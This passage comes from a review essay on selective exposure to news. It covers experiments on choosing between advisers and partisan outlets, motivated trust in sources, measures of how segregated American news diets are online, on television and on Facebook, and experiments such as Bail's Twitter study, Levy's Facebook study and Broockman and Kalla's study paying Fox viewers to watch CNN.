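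This rule counts how often advice is correct but does not account for how often it would change the person's guess. It seems sensible because, in the problems with silence, the green-leaning adviser reveals the colour 58 per cent of the time and the orange-leaning one only 42 per cent. But most of what the green-leaning adviser reveals is that the ball is green, which the person was going to guess anyway.

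Participants who did well on a set of reasoning puzzles made this mistake less often. In the top quarter of scores, 52 per cent chose well and 14 per cent sought confirmation, compared with 13 and 30 per cent in the bottom quarter. People who sought confirmation made much better guesses when the experimenters assigned them the better adviser, so they could use good advice they wouldn't have chosen.

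Participants of every type gave relatively more weight to reports against their prior than to reports in favour of it. Lord, Ross and Lepper saw the reverse with the death penalty. The contrast suggests that their result depends on people caring about the subject or doubting the evidence.

The experiment also shows that the defence of like-minded sources depends on how outlets mislead. The voter's own outlet is the better choice if outlets mislead by reporting what their readers expect. She may do better with the other one if they mislead mainly by leaving out inconvenient facts, as the newspapers do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. Suppose each outlet prints only conclusive evidence, and prints it 70 per cent of the time when it helps the outlet's side and 30 per cent of the time when it hurts. Since the voter thinks jobs were probably lost, she should read the outlet that is more likely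 to print proof that they weren't.

Feiler (2007), in *Behavioral Biases in Information Acquisition*, describes an earlier experiment in which participants played a guessing game whose payoffs made them prefer one of two possible states. They could consult either the source that would earn them the most on average or a less informative one that might confirm the state they preferred. They chose the less informative source in around half of all trials.

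A taste for good news may not explain all of Feiler's result. Charness and colleagues found that many people chose confirming sources even when neither colour was better news than the other. Some people in Feiler's experiment may have made the same reasoning mistake, so the share who were paying for comfort could be well below half.

### News with a known slant

In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) studied what people want from political news, which experiments with urns can't show. They led American voters to believe that an outlet reported the news with a right-wing bias, a left-wing bias or no bias, then measured how many wanted a newsletter featuring its articles. More than 7,000 people who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020 took part.

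Right-wing voters were much less interested in the newsletter when they believed the outlet had a left-wing bias, but a right-wing bias did not put them off. Left-wing voters showed the opposite pattern. Chopra and colleagues think people trade off accuracy against the pleasure of having their views confirmed. People lose both when an outlet is slanted against them, but when it is slanted their way, the extra pleasure makes up for the lost accuracy.

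This is some of the best evidence for the comfort account, since people who wanted only accurate news might be expected to avoid slant of either kind. But limited attention could produce much the same pattern. Suppose the voter is 70 per cent sure that jobs were lost and has three outlets to choose from. One leans her way and one leans the other way, and each reports falsely only when the truth is against its side, in 30 per cent of such cases. The third is neutral and errs 15 per cent of the time whatever the truth is. Her chance of voting the right way is 91 per cent with her own side's outlet, 85 per cent with the neutral one and 79 per cent with the other side's. Learning that an outlet was biased in her direction would therefore give her no reason to want it less.

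The best choice of outlet depends on what people think bias does. In this example, a biased outlet makes its mistakes in one direction but makes no more of them overall than a neutral one. If people think that bias adds mistakes, the neutral outlet can easily be the better choice. A neutral outlet that was wrong only 5 per cent of the time in either direction would give the voter a 95 per cent chance of being right. An experiment that told people how often each outlet was wrong, as well as which way it leaned, would show whether they were seeking accuracy or comfort.

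### Is the trust itself a bias?

Fischer and colleagues found that people expect agreeable items to be better, and Metzger and colleagues found that people rate agreeable sources as more credible. Both results seem to favour the accuracy account, because people are choosing what they think is good, but what they want to believe may bias that judgement. Someone who wants to believe that jobs were lost can convince herself by deciding that anyone who denies it is unreliable, and will then feel that she is only being careful about her sources.

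Asking a reader why she distrusts a source doesn't show whether she seeks accuracy or comfort, since she would give the same answer whether her distrust came from evidence or from wishful thinking. Watching her react to an unwelcome report doesn't help either, because Gentzkow and Shapiro's Bayesian reader would also trust the source less. Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, note that many experiments on trust in information have this weakness.

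Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoids this problem by sending people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source. Each participant has a median estimate for some quantity, a figure they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. A source then says the truth is higher or lower than that figure, and the participant judges whether the source is truthful.

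Suppose the voter's median is 5,000 jobs lost, and an unknown source says that the true figure is higher. By her own lights, a truthful source had a 50 per cent chance of saying so. A source that always says the opposite of the truth had a 50 per cent chance too. The odds that the source is truthful are therefore

odds after the message = odds before × (0.5 ÷ 0.5) = odds before

If she still trusts the source more when it says "higher" than when it says "lower", agreement with her prior can't be the reason, because both messages are equally far from what she expected. Something other than Bayesian inference is affecting her trust in the source.

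Thaler found that people gave more credit to messages that suited their politics. This happened on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. So at least part of people's trust in sources that agree with them comes from motivated reasoning.

The test relies on people knowing their own medians. If the voter says 5,000 but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the figure is higher, a message of "higher" should raise her trust in the source from 50 to 60 per cent without any wishful thinking. This could explain Thaler's results only if people reported medians that systematically understated their political leanings across seven topics. That is possible, but motivated trust is the simpler explanation.

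*Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media* concludes, however, that American partisans on both sides did not judge a news excerpt blindly by its source. In the experiment, they rated the accuracy of an excerpt that was either true or false and was labeled as coming from CNN, labeled as coming from Fox News or shown with no source.

### What happens when accuracy is known

Oprea and Yuksel studied a belief that people enjoy holding, that they are smarter than average. In the main part of their experiment, 100 students took a short IQ test and then used a slider to show how likely they thought they were to have scored in the top half. They earned more, on average, by reporting their beliefs honestly. After 45 seconds, each student could also see the slider of a partner who had scored in the same half.

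The less confident member of each pair moved, on average, 53 per cent of the way towards the more confident one. The more confident member moved only 9 per cent of the way down, which could have been chance. Among students who had scored in the bottom half, talking to a partner who had also scored there made the less confident one 17 percentage points surer, mistakenly, of being in the top half.

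The gap between 53 and 9 per cent doesn't prove wishful thinking. If one partner says 85 per cent and the other says 60, both think they are probably in the top half, so a Bayesian who said 85 and took the 60 at face value would become more confident. Oprea and Yuksel therefore compared the students with a Bayesian who takes a partner's slider at face value and with one who knows how overconfident students usually are. By either standard, the students responded to sliders that pointed to a high score and almost entirely ignored those that pointed to a low one.

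The students never learned how accurate their partners were. But halfway through, Oprea and Yuksel gave them the result of a test that the students knew was right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who was 60 per cent sure of being in the top half should become 82 per cent sure after a good result and 33 per cent sure after a bad one. The students' responses were close to this, and they gave bad results as much weight as good ones. The results also removed most of the extra overconfidence that the partners had produced.

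The same students, holding the same flattering belief, accepted unpleasant news when they knew how accurate it was and dismissed it when they had to judge its accuracy themselves. The two responses came less than a minute apart. Oprea and Yuksel call this "motivated assignment of accuracy". In a further treatment with 60 other students, where chance decided which group each student was in, seeing a partner's slider had no such effect.

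The results don't fully separate a preference for good news from a preference for expected news, because most of the students already thought they were in the top half. Only 16 of the 100 started out thinking they probably weren't. These students showed no sign of favouring partners who shared their low opinion of themselves, but 16 students are too few to settle the question.

Bolte and Fan (2022) found a similar pattern in how people count sources. Their participants received signals about their own IQ scores, and two identical signals might have come from one source. Participants generally underestimated how likely this was, especially when the signals were flattering. That difference disappeared when the signals were about something unrelated to their egos. Bolte and Fan suggest that people may overlook repetition to keep a pleasant belief.

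These experiments suggest that seeking accuracy and seeking comfort partly overlap. A reader can sincerely pick the outlet she considers most accurate when her wish to be right has already influenced that judgment. This would explain why Fischer and colleagues' participants chose by expected quality and why a limit on reading made them more one-sided. It also fits Montanari and Nunnari's result, since their participants had no reason to inflate either expert's accuracy and the numbers left no room to do so. Thaler's experiment shows that motivated trust exists, but not how much it contributes to ordinary distrust, some of which arises because readers have noticed that an outlet is unreliable.

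If this is right, telling people how accurate their sources are should do more good than telling them to be open-minded. Oprea suggested to the journalism site Nieman Lab that an objective record of how often an outlet or a journalist had been right might be a start. But students in a laboratory believed the 75 per cent figure because they had no reason to suspect the experimenters of taking sides. A reader who disliked a published score for Fox News or NPR could decide that whoever produced it was unreliable too. A score would also do nothing for people like those in Charness and colleagues' experiment, who could see every error rate and still picked the wrong adviser.

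## How one-sided people's news diets are

Researchers can record every choice people make between two advisers in an experiment, but they can't observe voters' everyday news reading that closely. They estimate it from surveys, tracking software and companies' records, and their results differ partly because they measure different things.

### Asking people and tracking them

The simplest way to measure how one-sided people's news diets are is to ask them. In a survey report on media bubbles, Pew Research Center found that 20 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans got political news only from outlets whose audiences leaned their way. When Pew compared answers across three surveys, 48 per cent of Democrats and 34 per cent of Republicans had used outlets with mixed or opposing audiences in at least two of them, while 27 per cent of Democrats and 41 per cent of Republicans had no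 consistent pattern. The remaining quarter of each party kept to like-minded outlets in at least two surveys.

Survey answers depend on memory, and some people may name an outlet to show which side they are on. In *Media Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues compared survey answers with the browsing records of 3,354 American adults in early 2018. They asked each person to choose between Fox News, MSNBC and the Food Network, and scored every news site these people visited from left to right. On that scale, the visits of those who preferred Fox News and those who preferred MSNBC overlapped by 64 per cent. A stated preference for a partisan channel is therefore a rough guide to what someone reads.

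Tracking software doesn't rely on people's memory, but it mostly covers desktop computers and only people who agree to install it. In Peterson, Goel and Iyengar's *Partisan selective exposure in online news consumption*, a study of the 2016 American election, 14 per cent of those who completed the first survey agreed to install the software. Platforms' records cover far more people but don't show what those people watched on television.

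### Scoring outlets and articles

Researchers have to score outlets politically before a list of visits can show how one-sided someone's news diet is. They often base the scores on each outlet's audience. Wittenberg and colleagues used scores from Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who averaged the politics of the Facebook users who shared each site's links. On a scale from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), MSNBC scores −0.81, the *New York Times* −0.55, CNN −0.27 and Fox News 0.78.

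An outlet's audience can lean one way for reasons unrelated to slant, such as where readers live. Scoring articles by their outlet's audience also gives the same wire-service story different scores in different newspapers. Peterson and colleagues measured audiences but also had paid coders rate election articles from 1 (favours Democrats) to 5 (favours Republicans). Republicans made 71 per cent of the visits to Fox News's site and 27 per cent of those to the *New York Times*. The audiences were much further apart than the articles, which averaged 3.2 for Fox News and 2.6 for the *Times*. However, the coders often disagreed about whether an article was neutral, and if they tended to miss slant, the real difference in content was larger.

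Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, scored the slant of about a million articles that some 100 American outlets published in 2019. Two experts rated a sample of articles without seeing which outlet had published them, and the researchers trained a language model on these ratings. The model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the experts' average on articles left out of its training.

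One study found that only 30 per cent of the variation in slant is between outlets, while the other 70 per cent is between articles in the same outlet. At both the *New York Times* and Fox News, at least half the articles were neutral or leaned against the outlet's usual side.

The same reader can look balanced when scored by outlet and one-sided when scored by article. Negative scores are left-wing and positive scores are right-wing. Suppose a voter reads five articles from a left-leaning paper and five from a right-leaning one.

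| | Average slant of everything the paper prints | Average slant of the five articles she reads |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning paper | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right-leaning paper | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Her whole diet | 0 | +1.0 |

Scoring news diets only by outlet can make people seem more or less balanced than they are. A woman who divides her reading equally between a left-leaning and a right-leaning paper would score as perfectly balanced, even if she read only the first paper's conservative columnist and the second's most partisan editorials. A neighbour who read only the left-leaning paper's neutral reports of council meetings would score as one-sided.

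### What web tracking finds

Most web studies score outlets. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, used an isolation index, which Peterson and colleagues later applied to the two parties:

isolation = average Republican share of the audience at sites Republicans visit − the same average for sites Democrats visit

Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how segregated conservatives' and liberals' news audiences are, using an index that is 0 if both groups visit the same sites in the same proportions and 1 if they never visit the same site. The index for online news in 2009 was 0.075. A Benton Institute summary of the study gives lower figures for broadcast television (0.018), cable television (0.033) and local newspapers (0.048), and a higher one for national newspapers (0.104). Contact with neighbours was significantly more segregated than online news. Tucker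 and Nagler (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, also argue that people who blame social media for echo chambers overlook how segregated Americans already are by where they live.

These indices make news diets look less one-sided than they are. Suppose there are only two news sites and the parties make equal numbers of visits. If each party makes 60 per cent of its visits to its favourite site, the index is only 0.04, the square of the difference between 0.6 and 0.4. An index of 0.075 corresponds to a split of about 64 to 36. That is close to the 66 per cent who would choose the agreeing article in the experiments that Hart and colleagues pooled. The 2009 web data therefore don't show that people's preference for agreement disappears outside the laboratory.

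By 2016 the divide was wider. Peterson and colleagues tracked 1,076 people from August until election day. Republicans visited news sites whose audiences were, on average, 55 per cent Republican, while Democrats visited sites whose audiences were 34 per cent Republican. That gap gives an index of 0.21, three times the comparable figure for 2009. For stories about the election, the index was 0.33. In the two-site example, these values correspond to splits of about 73 to 27 and 79 to 21. The election may explain part of the rise, since the 2009 data came from a quieter year. Local news sites had an index of only 0.06, so the divide doesn't come from people reading about their own town.

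Guess (2021), in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, gives each person's news diet a single score for slant and measures how much the two parties' scores overlap. The overlap was nearly 65 per cent in 2015 and roughly 50 per cent in 2016. Most people had fairly moderate diets, about a quarter of which came from mainstream news sites and portals. A small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites.

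These findings are compatible. The average Democrat and the average Republican read noticeably different news, and few people in either party read only news from their own side.

Wittenberg and colleagues report that scholars have found similar overlap online in Israel, Germany and Spain. Survey responses suggest that news audiences are unusually divided in the United States and that people are much less selective in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

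### Television

Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, point out that Americans get far more of their news from television than from the web. They used two Nielsen panels from 2016 to 2019. One tracked the television viewing of about 85,000 people in an average month, and the other tracked the desktop browsing of about 60,000. They counted a person as segregated in a month if she spent at least half of her news time on sources from one political side.

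By this measure, about 17 per cent of Americans were segregated through television and 4 per cent through the web. The television figure depends heavily on the definition, which classes CNN as left-wing. If only MSNBC counts as left-wing and the threshold rises to three-quarters of a person's news time, the figure falls to about 9 per cent. Under similarly strict rules, the web figure is 1 per cent.

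Gentzkow and Shapiro found cable television less segregated than the web, but their index compares the audiences of each medium regardless of size. Muise and colleagues report a share of all Americans, most of whom read little news online, so even a very divided web audience would produce a small share. Cable audiences may also have grown further apart between 2009 and 2016.

Segregation was usually temporary. About one in four people with a partisan television diet still had one six months later, compared with about one in 20 of those with a partisan web diet. Some of the turnover on the web is probably chance. Someone who reads three articles a month and picks between two outlets by tossing a coin will read only one side in a quarter of months. If she reads ten, this will happen in about one month in 500. Light readers can therefore move in and out of an "echo chamber" without preferring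 either side.

Television news diets were also more exclusive. Most people who watched mainly Fox News watched little other news, and most who watched mainly MSNBC rarely watched any other news except CNN. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) linked viewing records to surveys and administrative data, and also found that few partisans who watched their own side's channel watched the other side's. About one American in seven watched more than eight hours of partisan television a month.

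However, weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party made up more than half of these channels' audiences. Broockman and Kalla argue that people come to a channel for features unrelated to politics, then keep watching out of habit even if they don't fully share its slant. None of the theories of selective exposure is needed to explain why those people watch.

### Articles that reach people through a feed

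Facebook shows people individual articles, so scoring only the outlets can miss much of the difference in what they read. Braghieri and colleagues measured the average slant of the articles that registered Republicans and Democrats clicked on. On a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, the parties were 0.78 points apart, almost as far as the average Fox News article is from the average *New York Times* article (0.88 points). When the researchers gave every article its outlet's average score instead, the gap shrank to about 0.5. Braghieri and colleagues report that a 2023 Facebook study by González-Bailón and colleagues likewise found that the parties differed in which outlets they read, and even more in which articles.

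The Facebook data cover only articles that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, and highly slanted articles were about four times as likely as centrist ones to reach that mark. But a separate panel that tracked people's browsing produced almost the same gap.

That panel, which included 1,613 registered Democrats and Republicans, also shows how people reached each article:

| How the visit to the outlet began | Gap in slant between the parties | Gap between readers of the same outlet |
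|---|---|---|
| Social media | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Outlet's own homepage | 0.50 | 0.01 |

People who started at a homepage were about as divided overall as those who came from social media, but almost entirely because they had chosen different outlets. Within the same outlet, Republicans and Democrats who started at the homepage read articles with much the same slant. This fits poorly with the idea that people read for comfort, since they can easily skip unwelcome headlines on a homepage. It fits better with the idea that people choose an outlet they trust and then read what it prints. The evidence is modest because the panel is small and Republicans who visit the *New York Times* homepage may not be typical of Republicans.

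The difference matters for the argument from limited attention, because an outlet that is a sensible choice when read directly can be nearly worthless when friends choose which of its articles a reader sees. In the earlier example, the voter's own outlet raised her chance of voting the right way from 70 to 85 per cent because it sometimes printed unwelcome news. If she sees its articles only through a feed that drops half of the unwelcome ones, her chance falls to 77.5 per cent. If the feed drops all of them, it stays at 70.

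Most of the gap on Facebook comes from what people's feeds show them. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that if people clicked at random on what appeared in their feeds, the gap would still be 83 per cent as large. On Google, people's politics were more closely related to the results they followed than to the results they saw. A search engine responds to a question, while a Facebook feed reflects the friends and pages a person has already chosen. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that a feed containing only what friends shared would produce at least 60 per cent of the existing gap in what people see. Users' own choices therefore partly explain that gap, although few people choose their friends to get news.

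People may also choose articles for reasons that have little to do with politics. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, asked 370 Americans to pick one article from a ranked list of ten on each of four topics. Participants saw each article's headline and a label of left, centre or right, but not the outlet's name. For 204 of them, the articles also showed numbers of likes and shares, which the researchers had assigned at random. Articles with the most likes got 21 per cent of the clicks, compared with 7 per cent for those with the fewest. The article at the top of the list got 18 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the one at the bottom.

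The number of likes predicted people's choices better than either political stance or rank alone. The comparison puts stance at a slight disadvantage, because the model estimated 20 parameters for stance from 816 clicks and only one for likes. The researchers had also exaggerated the differences between high and low like counts. But the random assignment shows that popularity affects choices, and someone with little time might reasonably take popularity as a sign of quality. If her friends all share her politics, choosing what is popular among them will give her a one-sided news diet, whether or not she wants one.

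### A country without party newspapers

Finland's main outlets don't line up with its political parties, so a measure based on partisan outlets would detect little one-sidedness there. In *Audience Capture, Selective Exposure, Affective Assimilation or Ideological Sorting?*, Malkamäki and Gronow (2026) examined 107,005 posts in which 10,646 Finnish Twitter users linked to climate news between 2015 and 2023. They sorted the users into three political blocs based on retweets, then separated the choice of outlet from the choice of article.

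The blocs differed in the outlets they used. In a typical three-month period, 77 per cent of active users on the liberal left posted something from a mainstream outlet, compared with 46 per cent on the conservative right. For tabloids, the figures were about 15 per cent on the left and 39 per cent on the right. Malkamäki and Gronow think tabloids may have adapted to a conservative audience, as outlets do in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of reputation, but they did not measure what the tabloids printed.

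For articles, the index is positive when users who post the same article from an outlet tend to belong to the same bloc, and negative when they tend to belong to different blocs. Between the liberal left and the conservative right, it rose from −0.21 in 2015 to 0.16 in late 2022. The 2015 figure is too imprecise to rule out zero, and the 2022 figure is only just distinguishable from zero. For the other two pairs of blocs, the index stayed mostly negative. The two most opposed blocs therefore began to post different articles from the same outlets, but choice of article divided them much less than choice of outlet did.

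People often post articles to persuade others, and they may read many that they never post. The theories of limited attention and doubt about sources concern how people inform themselves, so what people share is a weak test of those theories.

### The heaviest consumers

Most people take in little news. Only 4 per cent of the web visits that Peterson and colleagues recorded were to news sites, and Nieman Lab, reporting on Guess's research, noted that most Americans don't read much about politics. The people who pay the least attention to news mostly have moderate diets. Limited attention need not make a diet one-sided, because someone without a firm view has no like-minded source to prefer and can follow portals and evening bulletins with almost no effort.

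The habits of people with the most partisan news diets are harder to explain. In the television data, the most partisan groups made up 21 per cent of Americans but 64 per cent of all time spent watching news. On average, their members watched nearly seven times as much news as other Americans. The group that mainly watched MSNBC spent almost two hours a day on news, while a group that mainly watched broadcast bulletins spent 21 minutes. On the web, the most partisan 6 per cent of Americans accounted for 28 per cent of the time spent on news.

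Models of scarce attention predict that people who are already sure of their views will follow little news. In Che and Mierendorff's model, people with extreme beliefs decide at once without reading, and in Suen's, readers stop when another report is no longer worth the time. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of her side and still watches two hours of news a day is watching for some reason other than to make up her mind.

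She may still have little attention to give each question, because new ones come up every day. And in the two-expert model, a second friendly expert with independent errors helps more than an opposing one. That supports consulting several like-minded outlets, but many of these viewers stay with one channel, whose presenters are likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

Doubt about source quality is no better an explanation. The case for a narrow range of sources is strongest for someone who hears only one report. Someone with two hours a day for news has time to compare outlets and learn their slants, and in the example based on Sethi and Yildiz's model, even two readings of a new outlet helped a good deal. If she won't give the other side even that much time, either she has already decided it is worthless or she isn't watching to learn. A taste for agreement explains her viewing more easily.

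The pattern may be weaker than it looks. Unlike broadcast networks, cable channels show news all day, so anyone who wants hours of television news will end up on a channel that Muise and colleagues class as partisan. For some of those hours, the television is probably just on in the background. Wittenberg and colleagues found that people who preferred a partisan channel gave only a slightly larger share of their web browsing to news than people who preferred the Food Network, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

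Comparing heavy viewers with light ones also mixes the effect of time with the effect of conviction, because people who care most about politics both watch more and hold firmer views. The theories are about how one person's choices change when she has more or less time. Nielsen's panels follow the same people for months, so researchers could check whether a viewer's news diet becomes more varied in the weeks when she watches more.

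## What happens when people hear the other side

Tracking data can't show how one-sided news affects people, because those who choose it may differ in many ways from those who don't. Experimenters avoid this problem by changing what randomly chosen people see. They have paid Republicans to follow Democrats on Twitter, paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, and ranked like-minded posts lower in Facebook users' feeds.

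### What each account predicts

If people like the voter avoid the other side for comfort, and so miss evidence that would correct them, hearing the other side should moderate their views. But under the bias account, someone who judges evidence by its conclusion, as the students in the death-penalty study did, may instead think up objections and end up surer than before. Because the account is consistent with either result, how people's opinions change is a weak test of it.

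Martinez and Tenev's account predicts that exposure will do little, because people give little weight to reports far from their own estimates, but it doesn't predict that people will move away from what they hear. In the worked example, the voter moved her estimate 430 jobs towards a report that was 4,000 jobs away. A Bayesian moves away from a report only if she thinks its source is wrong more often than chance, as with Begby's anti-peers. Exposure can still backfire in a weaker sense if a distrusted report replaces one she would have learned more from.

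If people know how good each outlet is and only lack time, hearing the other side should change their beliefs but rarely their votes. If their trust is already distorted, as in the model by Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, they will keep giving their own side's outlets too much weight, which should leave much of the disagreement in place.

To tell these accounts apart, we need to know people's opinions, whether they learn facts from a source they distrust, and whether they keep using it once nobody pays them to.

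### A month of opposing tweets

The main evidence of a backfire comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets. About 65 per cent of invited Democrats and 57 per cent of invited Republicans accepted.

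The researchers measured opinions with ten policy statements, each on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans invited to follow the liberal account ended up 0.12 points more conservative than other Republicans, or about 0.11 standard deviations. The average would shift by that much if each of them moved one step on one statement and one in five moved a second step. Invited Democrats ended up 0.02 points more liberal than other Democrats, which could easily be chance.

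Bail and colleagues report larger effects for people who complied more fully. Among Republicans, the effect is 0.19 for those who followed the account throughout and 0.60 for the 53 who answered every question about its tweets correctly. This increase comes mostly from how the effects are calculated, so it is weak evidence that more exposure has a larger effect. Each estimate is the difference between everyone invited and everyone not invited, divided by the share who complied. A stricter definition of compliance gives a smaller share, and so a larger result from the same difference. The larger estimates are no more certain than the original 0.12, since all three are between 2.5 and 2.8 times their standard errors.

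### Does the backfire come from rational distrust?

Martinez and Tenev reanalysed these data to support their theory. They compared average scores at the start and end of the study:

| Group | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, not invited | 5.45 | 5.45 | 0 |
| Democrats, not invited | 2.29 | 2.25 | −0.04 |
| **Gap between them** | 3.16 | 3.21 | +0.05 |
| Republicans, invited | 5.45 | 5.55 | +0.10 |
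| Democrats, invited | 2.36 | 2.35 | −0.01 |
| **Gap between them** | 3.09 | 3.20 | +0.11 |

(One gap differs slightly from the averages above it because of rounding.)

The gap between the parties grew about twice as much among people invited to follow the opposing account. But the extra growth was only 0.06 points, which is 1 per cent of the scale's full range and about 2 per cent of the initial gap.

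A difference this small could be noise. Bail and colleagues' results imply standard errors of about 0.045 for the effect on Republicans and 0.026 for the effect on Democrats, which together give about 0.05 for the effect on the gap. The plausible range for the effect on the gap is therefore roughly −0.04 to 0.16, which includes zero. The evidence is stronger after Bail and colleagues adjust for people's starting scores and 12 other characteristics, which raises the effect on the gap to 0.14, with a range of roughly 0.04 to 0.24.

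Nearly all of that comes from Republicans. Bail and colleagues had predicted that conservatives would react more strongly, so they didn't single out Republicans after seeing the results. Even so, the difference between the two parties' reactions, 0.12 against 0.02, is slightly less than twice its standard error. The study is stronger evidence that some Republicans reacted badly than that Republicans react worse than Democrats.

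Martinez and Tenev suggest that Twitter was moving members of both parties in a liberal direction, while other news was moving Republicans to the right. In their explanation, the opposing account made participants trust Twitter less, which weakened its liberal influence. Republicans therefore drifted right, and Democrats drifted left more slowly than they otherwise would have. Martinez and Tenev don't claim that their model generally predicts growing disagreement.

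This explanation fits every row of the table, but it relies on two opposing influences that nobody measured, and these must have cancelled out among the Republicans who received no invitation. It also departs from the model, in which a reader receives one report and can't tell what kind of source it came from. On Twitter, all the unwelcome messages came through a single account. A participant who distrusted that account had no obvious reason to start distrusting the accounts she had chosen herself, and she could still read them.

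Anger explains the Republicans' shift just as well. A Republican who reads Democratic politicians every day for a month may become annoyed and answer the next survey more defiantly. But anger should move Democrats to the left compared with Democrats who received no invitation, while a weaker liberal pull from Twitter should move them to the right. The raw averages show a difference of 0.03 to the right, and the adjusted estimates show 0.02 to the left. Neither is distinguishable from zero, so the data don't favor either explanation.

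Bail and colleagues couldn't identify the mechanism either, but they mention other possibilities. Participants may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind. Republicans may have reacted to the women and members of ethnic minorities whose messages the liberal account retweeted, or to political elites, who are more polarised than ordinary voters.

### News instead of politicians

Ordinary news from the other side didn't backfire in a much larger experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*. (The Levy who wrote about covid misinformation is a different author.) Levy recruited American Facebook users through advertisements and divided them at random into three groups. He invited one group to subscribe to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and another to subscribe to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. The third received no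 invitation. A 2019 draft of the paper reports 37,492 participants, about half of whom accepted at least one of the outlets they were offered. Levy didn't ask participants to read anything, and surveyed them again about two months later.

Participants did read some of the posts that appeared in their feeds. Levy tracked the browsing of those who installed a browser extension. In the first two weeks, offering them opposing outlets added 31 posts to feeds of about 2,200. Visits to those outlets' websites rose from 1.7 to 3.0 per person. Few participants unsubscribed during that time.

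This is hard to explain if people avoid the other side because they can't bear it or think it worthless. Many participants were willing to read opposing news when it took no effort to find. Their habits didn't change much, though, since people in the comparison group made about 13 visits to similar outlets on their own side. Participants were also more likely to accept outlets they saw as moderate or close to their own politics, which fits Martinez and Tenev's view that people trust moderate disagreement more than extreme disagreement.

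The outlets' politics had almost no effect on what people thought about the issues. Being offered conservative outlets instead of liberal ones moved opinions 0.003 standard deviations to the right. Ro'ee Levy estimates that if a liberal's Facebook feed became like a conservative's for two months, her opinions would move 3 per cent of the way towards the conservative's, and he rules out a shift of more than 7 per cent. Participants' opinions showed no sign of moving away from the views they read.

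Their feelings changed slightly more. Each participant rated both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Offering people opposing outlets rather than like-minded ones narrowed the gap between the two ratings by 0.58 degrees, or by 0.97 among people who subscribed. Among Americans generally, that gap had grown by 3.83 degrees over the 20 years to 2016. The clearest change was in how hard people found it to see things from the other party's point of view.

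Levy thinks participants learned why the other side holds its positions without coming to share them. That is plausible, because Frimer and colleagues found that people know less about the other side's reasons than about their own side's. A truth-seeker could respond the same way. The voter might read that her opponents worry about low pay, think better of them, and still believe that the wage rise reduced employment.

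Bail and colleagues found a backfire, but Levy didn't. Levy suggests this is because opposing politicians upset people more than opposing news outlets do. Bail and colleagues also paid people to keep following the account, so some may have kept reading tweets they would normally have stopped reading. If so, the backfire may have resulted more from paying people to read what annoys them than from hearing the other side.

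### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Levy's participants saw about two extra opposing posts a day. Broockman and Kalla (2025) tested much heavier exposure in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They recruited 763 Fox News viewers who said they watched about 14 hours of the channel a week. According to CJR (2022), the recruits came from a pool of registered voters who watched less than half an hour of CNN a month, and 92 per cent called themselves Republicans. Broockman and Kalla offered a random 40 per cent of the recruits $15 an hour to watch CNN on weekday evenings, and used weekly quizzes to check that they did. From 31 August to 25 September 2020, this group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or just over 20 hours in total.

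They learned about things that Fox had covered little. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that they were 6 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States. They were also 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. The groups were small enough that any one of these differences could be partly due to chance, so the consistent pattern matters more than the exact figures.

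Lempinen (2022) adds in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that the viewers who switched became more critical of Donald Trump and thought less of Fox. They were more likely to agree that Fox would not report a mistake by Trump. But they trusted Biden no more than before, and their views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed.

The viewers learned from CNN even though their opinion of it didn't improve, which counts against the idea that people ignore reports from outlets they distrust. Martinez and Tenev could reply that the reader in their theory hears one report, while these viewers had 20 hours to judge whether CNN's reports were consistent with one another. That reply fits the theory, but it also means that the theory doesn't justify selective exposure for people who have that much time to judge an outlet.

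Limited attention doesn't excuse them either. They already watched one channel for 14 hours a week, so they could have given an hour to another. They also had more to learn from the other channel than the two-expert model suggests. In that model, biased sources make false reports, but Broockman and Kalla think the more important problem is that partisan channels leave out news that hurts their side, which they call "partisan coverage filtering". When sources mislead by leaving things out, the opposing source can be the more useful one, as Charness and colleagues showed in their experiment with coloured balls.

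The researchers chose Fox viewers because Trump was president and they expected Fox to hide news about his performance. Lempinen reports that under a Democratic president they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox instead. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether Republicans have more to learn from the other side than Democrats do. The experiment also didn't fully replace Fox with CNN. According to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, the researchers did not tell participants to stop watching Fox, and some recorded it to watch later.

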